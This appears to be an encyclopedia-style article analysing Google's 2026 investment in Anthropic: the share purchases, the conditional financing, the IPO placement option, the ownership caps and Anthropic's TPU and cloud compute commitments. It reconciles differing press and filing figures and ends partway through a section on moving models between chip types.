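# Google as Anthropic's Rival and Backer: The April 2026 Investment of up to $40 Billion

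## The two companies and the April 2026 announcement

On 24 April 2026 Google committed $10 billion in cash to Anthropic, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, and promised up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met set conditions. Google already owned part of Anthropic and supplied it with chips and data centre capacity. The two companies also compete directly, as Google's Gemini models do much the same work as Anthropic's Claude models for many of the same customers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes them as "at once partners and rivals".

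### Google and Anthropic

Google, the American company that runs the search engine, is based in Mountain View, California. Its parent company is Alphabet, and news reports use the two names almost interchangeably. Google DeepMind, a subsidiary, develops Gemini, a family of AI models that handle text, code, audio, images and video. Google launched Gemini in December 2023. Google Cloud rents computing capacity to other companies. Through a service called Vertex AI, it also sells access to Google's AI models and to other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

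The investment looks moderate next to Alphabet's capital spending. In April 2026 Alphabet raised its forecast of that spending for the year to between $180 billion and $190 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*. The investment's $10 billion in cash is about 5% of that, and the full $40 billion is a little over a fifth.

Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. They included the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Mollman (2023) wrote in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* that the founders had grown disillusioned with changes in OpenAI's strategy and culture. Anthropic sells Claude as a chatbot, as a service that programmers can build into their own software, and as Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits computer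 programs. Much of its income comes from businesses.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. The prospectus gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally choose a majority of its board. Business partners such as Google mostly hold non-voting shares, so a large investment does not give them proportionate control.

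By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was itself a very large company. It had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had also committed to pay $895.4 billion for computing capacity, more than fifty times that quarter's revenue.

### Compute, chips and gigawatts

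The industry calls that capacity compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) called compute capacity "the currency of the AI race". Training adjusts a model using huge amounts of data and can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Running a model also takes compute. Every question to a chatbot uses some, and an AI system that works for hours on a programming task uses a great deal. A developer that runs short therefore has to either slow its service to customers or do less training for its next model.

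Many AI developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) from the chipmaker Nvidia. Google designs an alternative, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with the chip company Broadcom as its main partner. Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all three, so it can match each job to the chip that suits it and avoid depending on one supplier.

Companies usually state the size of these deals in gigawatts, based on the electric power the data centres draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a more useful measure than the number of chips because chips differ so much. It is still a rough guide to computing ability, as newer chips tend to do more work with the same power.

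Run-rate revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company earning $2.5 billion in a month would have a run rate of $30 billion. For a business growing as fast as Anthropic, it can be several times what the company actually earned over the previous twelve months. Treating it as annual revenue assumes that the recent pace will last.

### Google's investments before April 2026

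Google and Anthropic had an investment agreement before the public knew of one. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that in October 2022 the two companies signed the first version of a side letter on Google's rights.

News of Google's investment came out in February 2023, when the companies announced that Anthropic would use Google's cloud services. They declined to comment on any investment, so the early figures come from unnamed sources and differ somewhat. Mollman, citing the *Financial Times*, gave $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, which implies a value of about $3 billion. Mollman also cited a *New York Times* report that the deal could value Anthropic at about $5 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google invests almost $400 million in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) gave a higher sum, citing a person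 familiar with the deal who also said that Anthropic did not have to spend the money on Google's cloud.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Google had already invested $550 million that year, more than earlier reports had estimated. Either the February reports missed part of the investment or Google added to it in the following months. The familiar $300 million figure is best treated as the lowest of several estimates.

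The next commitment is more certain because Anthropic confirmed it. In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion, with $500 million paid at once and $1.5 billion to follow over time, a company spokesperson said in *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (Hu, 2023). Google provided the money through a convertible note, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Bets $2 Billion, Inks Cloud Deal With Startup Anthropic* (2023). A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, in this case at Anthropic's next funding round. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff, puts Google's publicly reported total at $2.55 billion, which is the $550 million plus the $2 billion.

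In January 2025, Google agreed to invest over $1 billion more in Anthropic. NBC Miami, carrying a CNBC report, said this came on top of $2 billion and a 10% stake, which leaves out the earlier $550 million. Silicon Republic's *Google reportedly pumps $1bn more into Anthropic* (2025) put the new total at more than $3 billion. Adding the new money to the FTC's figure gives more than $3.5 billion, so Silicon Republic's total is correct but conservative.

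The best evidence of Google's stake in Anthropic came in March 2025, from court documents seen by the *New York Times*. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had invested more than $3 billion. Google could not own more than 15%, and it had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights. The filings also showed that Google was due to lend Anthropic another $750 million in September 2025, again as convertible debt. If it made that loan, Google had invested at least $3.75 billion by the start of 2026.

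News reports in 2026 still used the figures of 14% and $3 billion, though both were more than a year old by April. Anthropic had since raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. New shares shrink existing owners' percentages unless those owners buy more or convert their loans, so Google's share in April could have differed somewhat from 14%. The stake had grown in value, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. At the later valuation, a 14% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

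### April 2026

Anthropic began April 2026 with more customers than it could comfortably serve. Its run-rate revenue had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had passed $30 billion. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. Coding was a large part of the attraction. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled in the first weeks of the year, to over $2.5 billion.

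The same announcement set out an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity. DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) put the amount at roughly 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic expected this capacity to start coming online in 2027, too late to help customers that spring. Anthropic also signed a multi-year deal in April with CoreWeave, which rents out AI infrastructure.

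Early in April, OpenAI wrote to its shareholders about its advantage over Anthropic in compute, and said it expected its own capacity to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. In the middle of the month it accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute", GeekWire reported. As a competitor, OpenAI had an interest in making that claim, but Anthropic (2026) conceded part of it on 20 April, acknowledging that growth had placed an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. Reliability and performance had suffered, especially at peak hours, for users of its free plan and several of its paid plans.

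That admission came in the announcement of a new agreement with Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon added $5 billion and said that up to $20 billion more could follow, depending on "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expected useful amounts of that capacity within three months and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. Anthropic also said that Amazon remained its primary provider of cloud services and training capacity.

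Amazon had made a similar deal with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion alongside a $100 billion cloud contract. By late April there was a recognisable pattern, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer commits to buying the cloud company's capacity.

Google's commitment came on Friday 24 April, four days after Amazon's. Anthropic said that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, and would support a large expansion of its computing capacity. The capacity came to 5 gigawatts, which Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* counted as part of the new deal. But Observatorio Global's *Google to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*, a summary of CNBC's coverage, traced it to the agreement that Google, Broadcom and Anthropic had already announced. Adding the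 5 gigawatts to the 3.5 reported earlier in the month might therefore count some capacity twice.

Within one week, Anthropic had secured $15 billion from two of the world's largest technology companies, along with conditional promises of $50 billion more. Both companies were developing their own AI.

### Why reports gave two valuations

Anthropic's valuation in the April deal is $350 billion in some accounts and $380 billion in others. Both figures come from the funding round it completed in February, when it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which includes the new money. Its pre-money valuation, the value that investors and the company agreed on before the new money arrived, was therefore $350 billion.

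Anthropic used the lower valuation, $350 billion, when it described Google's investment. Bloomberg Law explained that this was the February valuation without the money raised in that round. The Free Press Journal's *Google To Infuse $40 Billion Into Anthropic In Major AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) used the higher figure, $380 billion, as did the summary of CNBC's report. The News International's *Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) gave $350 billion for Google's investment and $380 billion for the February round. The $30 billion difference is the money raised in February, not a disagreement about Anthropic's value. At either valuation, $10 billion is somewhat less than 3% of the company.

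Both valuations were already out of date. The News International also noted media reports that venture capital firms had offered to invest at valuations of as much as $800 billion. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Its run-rate revenue had by then passed $47 billion. Excluding the new money, that round valued the company at $900 billion, well over twice the valuation at which Google had invested five weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, estimated that a 14% stake would be worth roughly $135 billion at the May valuation.

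### A shareholder, a supplier and a competitor

Google has a large paper gain on its stake in Anthropic, but unlike an ordinary financial investor, it has to worry about what Anthropic will do with the money Google invests. The CMA recorded that the two companies compete in developing AI models, in selling access to them and in chatbots, while Google also supplies Anthropic with compute and distributes its models. When a business chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale. It may recover some of that loss, since Anthropic pays to run Claude partly on Google's chips and Google owns a share of Anthropic. But Google's money and chips also help Anthropic train the next Claude, which will compete with the next Gemini.

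Google also had other uses for its cash. In June 2026 Alphabet set out to raise $80 billion by selling shares to pay for its own AI infrastructure. It is puzzling that a company with so much to build, and a leading model to sell, would commit up to $40 billion to a rival and supply it with chips.

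## What Google bought and what depends on conditions

Anthropic's prospectus describes the deal in more detail than the April announcement did. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the terms. Google and Anthropic signed the agreement in March 2026, at least three weeks before they made it public. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. In April, Anthropic had announced that this additional investment could be up to $30 billion.

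### The shares

Google's $10.0 billion bought Series G-2 non-voting preferred shares. Private companies usually label their funding rounds by letter, so the name suggests an extension of Series G, the February round. Preferred shareholders are typically paid before ordinary shareholders if the company fails, and their shares typically turn into ordinary shares when the company lists on a stock exchange. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares under an agreement it signed in April.

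Google signed the deal in March, which helps explain why it invested at the February valuation, then only weeks old. The price looked much cheaper by late April, after Anthropic had grown rapidly that spring.

Since Anthropic's listing in November, Google has held its stake as Class N common stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but have no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google has little reason to accept a lower price because its own shares lack a vote.

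### Conditions on the further money

To draw on the further financing, Anthropic has to meet targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. Because the company is growing so fast, this is a harder test than run-rate revenue. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the listing (Parekh, 2026), but its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. The last quarter of 2025 would add at most a little over $2 billion, since the run rate was about $9 billion at the end of that year. Revenue for the twelve months to September was therefore about $35 billion, less than half the October run rate.

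The targets are secret. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, but it blacked out large parts of them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists Google's revenue targets and several conversion prices among the missing details. US securities rules let a company withhold information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but outsiders cannot check how far they rise by 2030.

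Access to Google's money also depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties. Amazon's simpler arrangement makes up to $15 billion available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under the two companies' own contracts. Amazon's funding therefore depends on the growth of Anthropic's business with Amazon, while Google's also depends on Anthropic's sales to all customers.

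Google can defer any funding that depends on the revenue targets. If Anthropic's growth stalled, it would still owe its suppliers for capacity, and Google could delay the money just when Anthropic needed it most. The conditional money is therefore more like funding for further growth than a reserve for hard times.

Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by 30 June. It had little need to, having raised $65 billion from investors in May.

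### The option and the private placement

The March agreement also gave Google an option to buy shares when Anthropic holds its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google could buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares at the IPO price, through a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers) alongside the public offering. Any purchase would reduce the further financing by the same amount.

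Google had not used the option when Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The next amendment, on 10 November, named Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners as buyers in a $26 billion placement that could go ahead only if the IPO did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) notes that each made a separate commitment.

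On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set its share price at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. Google had committed a sum of money rather than a number of shares, so it received fewer shares at the higher price. At $74, the middle of the expected range, it would have received 135,135,135 shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At $83 it received 120,481,927, according to the final prospectus as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). The prospectus describes the purchase as Google's "exercise in full of its option".

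Google therefore bought $10.0 billion of the placement, the same as Nvidia and a little under 40% of the total. The sale closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) reported that the seven companies had bought 313,253,007 shares for about $26.0 billion.

The option guaranteed Google a place in the sale, and Google paid the same price as public investors. Anthropic saved the underwriters' fee of about 56 cents a share. The buyers did not have to sign the usual lock-up agreements, which stop shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing. The placement shares are still restricted securities, so Google cannot resell them as freely as shares bought in the IPO.

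The purchase did not increase Google's total commitment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the sale reduced the further financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic received the money without having to meet the conditions on that financing, and perhaps sooner than it otherwise would have. Google gave up the protection of those conditions on half of the remaining sum and received shares that it could value on the open market. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7% above what Google had paid.

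AMD's $2.5 billion purchase similarly counted towards an earlier promise to buy shares. Nearly half of the $26 billion placement therefore came from money that Google and AMD had already committed. Google's $10 billion in November was part of the $40 billion announced in April, so adding the two would count it twice.

The remaining $10 billion also matters less to Anthropic than the original promise did. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the placement after fees and expenses, nearly twelve times what it can still request from Google.

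### Accounting for the $40 billion

Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, which matches the April announcement. Zinner's account of the prospectus gives $20 billion, which leaves $10 billion unexplained.

The IPO option cannot explain the difference. The prospectus gave the $20 billion figure before Google used the option, and the figure fell to $10 billion when Google used it. The option let Google invest part of the $20 billion early, so adding it to the $20 billion would count the same money twice.

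The Series H round in May is a much better candidate. Anthropic said the $65 billion it raised in that round included $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had already committed. Amazon supplied $5 billion of this. Anthropic did not say in its statement who supplied the other $10 billion, but that amount exactly matches the gap in Google's financing.

After Amazon bought $5 billion of Series H shares, its quarterly report listed $15 billion of its $20 billion in conditional financing as remaining, according to EconoTimes. If Google's agreement worked the same way, a $10 billion purchase in May would have cut Google's further financing from $30 billion to $20 billion. That would also explain why Rijo's figure differs from Zinner's, because the exhibits contain the agreement as the companies signed it in March, while the prospectus describes what was left by the autumn.

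This explanation could still hold even though Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June. Google could have bought Series H shares directly, which would have reduced the total available without Anthropic drawing on the rest. The stronger reason for doubt is Microsoft, which is also a large cloud company and an Anthropic shareholder. If some of the unattributed $10 billion came from Microsoft, part of the gap would need another explanation.

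Unlike Amazon's accounts, Alphabet's do not settle the matter. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, including Google's shareholding and its cloud contract. Only four were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings, and neither of Google's was among them. Anthropic's prospectus names Google, so Alphabet's filings apparently do not name Anthropic. A Google purchase in Series H is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed.

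If it is correct, the full $40 billion adds up as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Google's purchase | Amount | Conditional money left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | Series G-2 preferred shares | $10 billion | $30 billion | Bloomberg Law and Zinner |
| May | Series H shares | $10 billion | $20 billion | Inferred from the size of the gap and Amazon's example |
| November | Class N shares in the placement | $10 billion | $10 billion | Zinner |

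If the May purchase counts toward the $40 billion, Google had paid $30 billion of it within eight months of signing. Without that purchase, the confirmed total is $20 billion.

### The ownership cap

The agreement limits Google to 14.99% of Anthropic, almost the same as the 15% limit in the court documents of March 2025. Google can waive the cap. If it does not, it still has to provide the money, but the part that would take it over the limit stays as interest-free notes instead of becoming shares. A similar clause in the placement agreement allowed Google to take fewer shares and put the rest of its $10 billion into what the contract calls a rollover note.

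Amazon's holding is capped at 12%, a limit Amazon has declined to waive. Its older convertible notes, with $6.2 billion of principal, entitle it to about 1.84 billion shares, but because of the cap it could receive only about 293 million of them at the IPO. The rest of the notes became rollover notes, which will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash whatever is left when they mature. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic without the limit.

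After the listing, Google held 1,774,959,745 shares, or 13.4% of those outstanding, which was below its 14.99% cap. Its stake fell to about 13.3% once the underwriters had bought their extra shares. If Google invested its remaining $10 billion at $83 a share, it would own about 14.1%. That investment would take Google past the cap only if the share price fell below roughly $37.

Google may have even more room than this suggests. Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the IPO despite its 12% cap, which implies that the cap is based on a broader share count. If Google's cap uses the same count, Google's stake under it is closer to 11%.

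### What the first $10 billion bought

Google's first purchase, for $10 billion, gave it a new stake of about 2.8% in Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic had 350 shares before the deal, each worth $1 billion, to match its pre-money valuation of $350 billion. Google's $10 billion buys 10 newly issued shares, so its new stake is 10 of 360 shares.

Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at the same pre-money valuation, and Amazon bought $5 billion of the same Series G-2 shares as Google. If all the investors paid the same price per share, the company was valued at $395 billion after the three purchases, and Google's $10 billion bought about 2.5% of it. The 2.8% figure is slightly too high because it treats Google's purchase as the only investment at the $350 billion valuation.

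New shares have a larger effect on the calculation of Google's gain. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after the May round, but part of the increase from $350 billion was cash that other investors had paid in. Without that cash the valuation was $900 billion, or about $2.28 billion for each of the 395 shares, so Google's 10 shares were worth $22.8 billion. Simply dividing $965 billion by $350 billion gives growth of 2.8 times and a value of $27.6 billion, which is almost $5 billion too high.

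The error is larger at the IPO, where the headline valuations also depended on which shares people counted. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering and placement, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. Including the shares that options, staff awards and Amazon's notes will create, the count was 18.1 billion and the fully diluted valuation was about $1.51 trillion. Parekh had made the same point about the earlier price range, when headlines gave both $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

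At $83, each share Google bought in April is worth about 3.3 times what Google paid. This multiple is estimated because reports of the deal gave a valuation, $350 billion, and not a price per share. Each share had already risen to about 2.28 times its April price by the May round, which valued the company at $965 billion. The later $1.51 trillion valuation includes about $105 billion of new money from the IPO and the placement, so the existing company was worth about $1.40 trillion, or 1.45 times the May valuation. Multiplying the two increases gives 3.3. Dividing $1.51 trillion by $350 billion gives 4.3, which overstates the gain per share.

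On this estimate, Google paid about $25 a share, and its first $10 billion was worth about $33 billion at the IPO price, not $43 billion. The gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the calculation leaves out shares that Anthropic created between rounds for staff and acquisitions. It also assumes that the private valuations included the same kinds of shares as the $1.51 trillion figure. Even so, Google got far more shares in the first of its two confirmed $10 billion purchases (roughly 400 million) than in the second, in November (120 million).

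## The chips and cloud capacity Google supplies

In March 2026, Google and Anthropic signed an investment agreement and a hosting agreement, under which Anthropic buys computing capacity from Google until July 2033. The hosting agreement obliges Anthropic to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, about three times the maximum Google promised to invest. Anthropic also gets TPUs through Broadcom for data centres that other companies own and run.

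Anthropic rents the chips and the buildings on both routes. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

### Renting TPUs in Google Cloud

In the simpler arrangement, Google owns the TPUs and runs them in its own data centres. Anthropic uses the chips remotely and pays Google Cloud. Google has to find the buildings and electricity, replace chips that fail and install newer ones. When the contract ends, Google keeps the chips and can use them for Gemini or rent them to someone else.

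Google also trains and runs Gemini on TPUs, so Anthropic's supply depends partly on how many Google needs for itself. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers that compete with it could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### TPUs through Broadcom

In the second route, separate companies own the chips and the buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first large example, which involves more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs.

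AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, buys the racks that hold the chips. Lenders led by Apollo-managed funds have committed $34.5 billion to it, to be released in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and AI XPV Platform uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom has promised to cover part of any remaining loss.

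The racks also need a building with a large power supply. Fluidstack, a data centre operator, has arranged five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows money, builds the data centre and owns it. Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. At Lake Mariner, which TeraWulf is developing, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the racks. The building will therefore probably house at least one more generation of chips.

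Anthropic therefore pays both the owner of the chips and Fluidstack. Neither payment goes directly to Google, although Epoch AI notes that Google benefits commercially when more TPUs go into use. Google also supports the projects through lease guarantees, which cover part of the rent if Fluidstack cannot pay it.

Broadcom also leases equipment directly to Anthropic. Rijo found in the prospectus exhibits that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees for this equipment, and that Anthropic can cover the fees with up to $42 billion of notes. Anthropic redacted the price per pod (a large group of linked chips), so the exhibits do not show whether Anthropic pays more for a TPU through Broadcom or through Google Cloud.

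Anthropic is now extending the same approach through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, and describes the programme as a way for Anthropic to depend less on its competitors. The investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund some of Anthropic's new American sites, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

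These arrangements make Anthropic less dependent on Google's data centres, but not necessarily on its chips, since the five Fluidstack sites will run on TPUs. Anthropic gains some security at those sites because Google does not own the racks and cannot simply reassign them to Gemini.

### How much capacity Google has promised

Anthropic and Google announced the TPU capacity in three stages, and some of it appears in more than one announcement.

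The first agreement, in October 2025, gave Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs, with more than 1 gigawatt of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors calls it a cloud deal, which suggests Google would house most of the chips.

The second was the agreement with Google and Broadcom on 6 April 2026, for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027. Anthropic (2026) called it its "most significant compute commitment to date" and said the vast majority of the capacity would be in the United States. It also said the agreement built on the capacity announced in October, so the first gigawatt appears to be separate from the 3.5.

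The third announcement, made with the investment on 24 April, was for 5 gigawatts. That figure probably includes the earlier 3.5 gigawatts, since CNBC traced the 5 gigawatts to the agreement with Google and Broadcom. If so, Google's chips will give Anthropic a little over 6 gigawatts in total, including the October 2025 capacity. Adding all three announcements would give more than 9.5 gigawatts.

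The racks for the Fluidstack sites probably belong to an order that predates the April agreement, because they had begun to arrive by August 2026, before that agreement's capacity was due to start. Epoch AI connects them with Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. They could be part of the million TPUs from October or in addition to them.

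These totals are also plans, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes distinguishes capacity Anthropic has under contract from capacity that is powered, permitted and running.

### What Anthropic owes Google

Anthropic's October filing put its minimum commitment to Google at about $114.5 billion. A week later, the amended filing in November raised the figure to at least $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the two companies had amended the hosting agreement as late as October, so the extra $6.8 billion probably reflects a late change to the contract.

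The agreement runs from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, even because it uses less capacity than expected, it has to pay Google the difference, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can cancel only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem.

The commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. For Anthropic, it is nearly half of the roughly $35 billion it earned in the twelve months to September. Payments may well start lower and rise as Google delivers more capacity.

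Anthropic has taken on these fixed costs without similar guarantees from its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that they can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would owe the same minimum but have less revenue to pay it.

Fixed commitments have helped Anthropic as it has grown. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, but a year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them. Zinner reports that the prospectus attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance.

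Running short of compute is also expensive. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which took it from an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter to a loss, Rijo reported. That gives Anthropic good reason to sign long contracts, even strict ones.

Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity suppliers deliver, how they deliver it, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Because the sum is uncertain, the prospectus leaves it out of its table of contractual obligations. Google is only one of the providers, so Anthropic would not owe it the whole amount. Some of the money may pay for the capacity announced in April, which will start to come online in 2027.

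### The $200 billion press figure

An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year, well over twice the average annual minimum in the prospectus. Zinner, who had cited the report before the prospectus came out, concluded that the filing does not show whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

The minimum alone cannot account for the $200 billion, because if payments were spread evenly, Google would receive only about $82 billion of it in the first five years. The remaining $118 billion would equal nearly all of the lower estimate for the 2028 to 2031 TPU purchases, and some of the money for those purchases will go to other providers.

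The press figure may instead describe what Anthropic expects to spend, including some purchases beyond the minimum. Both figures could then be accurate and cover some of the same contracts. But $121.3 billion is the better measure of what Anthropic must pay Google, because it comes from a legal filing and applies whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

### Google's share of Anthropic's supply

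Google has the largest of Anthropic's three big cloud commitments. The table compares them with Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX that rents out Nvidia GPUs. The cloud figures come from Sean and the SpaceXAI figures mainly from Zinner.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a serious breach that Google does not remedy |
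| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | After a serious breach that Amazon does not remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

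The minimum Anthropic must pay Google is 44% of the $276.2 billion it owes the three cloud companies. Google's share of the yearly average is higher, at 48%, because the Amazon contract lasts longer.

Anthropic may pay SpaceXAI more than it pays Google in 2027. Their first contract was for $1.25 billion a month, but later deals will raise the payments to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026. The higher rate is more per year than the average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

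The SpaceXAI contracts give Anthropic flexibility that the Google contract does not. If demand for Claude weakened in 2027, Anthropic could give up SpaceXAI's capacity within months and keep using the capacity it has to pay for anyway. But SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice. If it did, Anthropic would have to replace a great deal of compute quickly, and Google would be one of the few suppliers large enough to provide it.

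Anthropic has also signed many smaller contracts. It agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity at a West Virginia campus, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, another cloud company. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a $10 billion agreement with Volta, then a seven-month-old startup, and compares Anthropic's buying to a hedging strategy.

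Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments came to $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November. Google's minimum was about 13.5% of that, which makes it an important supplier but far from the only one. Eight days later the total had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

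The 13.5% figure understates Anthropic's reliance on Google's technology because it leaves out TPUs that Anthropic leases from other companies. 22V Research (2026) estimates that custom chips from Broadcom will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade, while Nvidia's share will peak in 2027. Broadcom could supply Anthropic with other custom chips, but the large Broadcom deals announced so far are for TPUs. If the forecast is roughly right, Anthropic will depend much more on Google's chip designs than its payments to Google suggest.

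### Moving a model between chip types

Anthropic could reduce that dependence by moving work from TPUs to Trainium or GPUs. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. These are easy to copy to another computer, but the software that calculates with them is harder to move.

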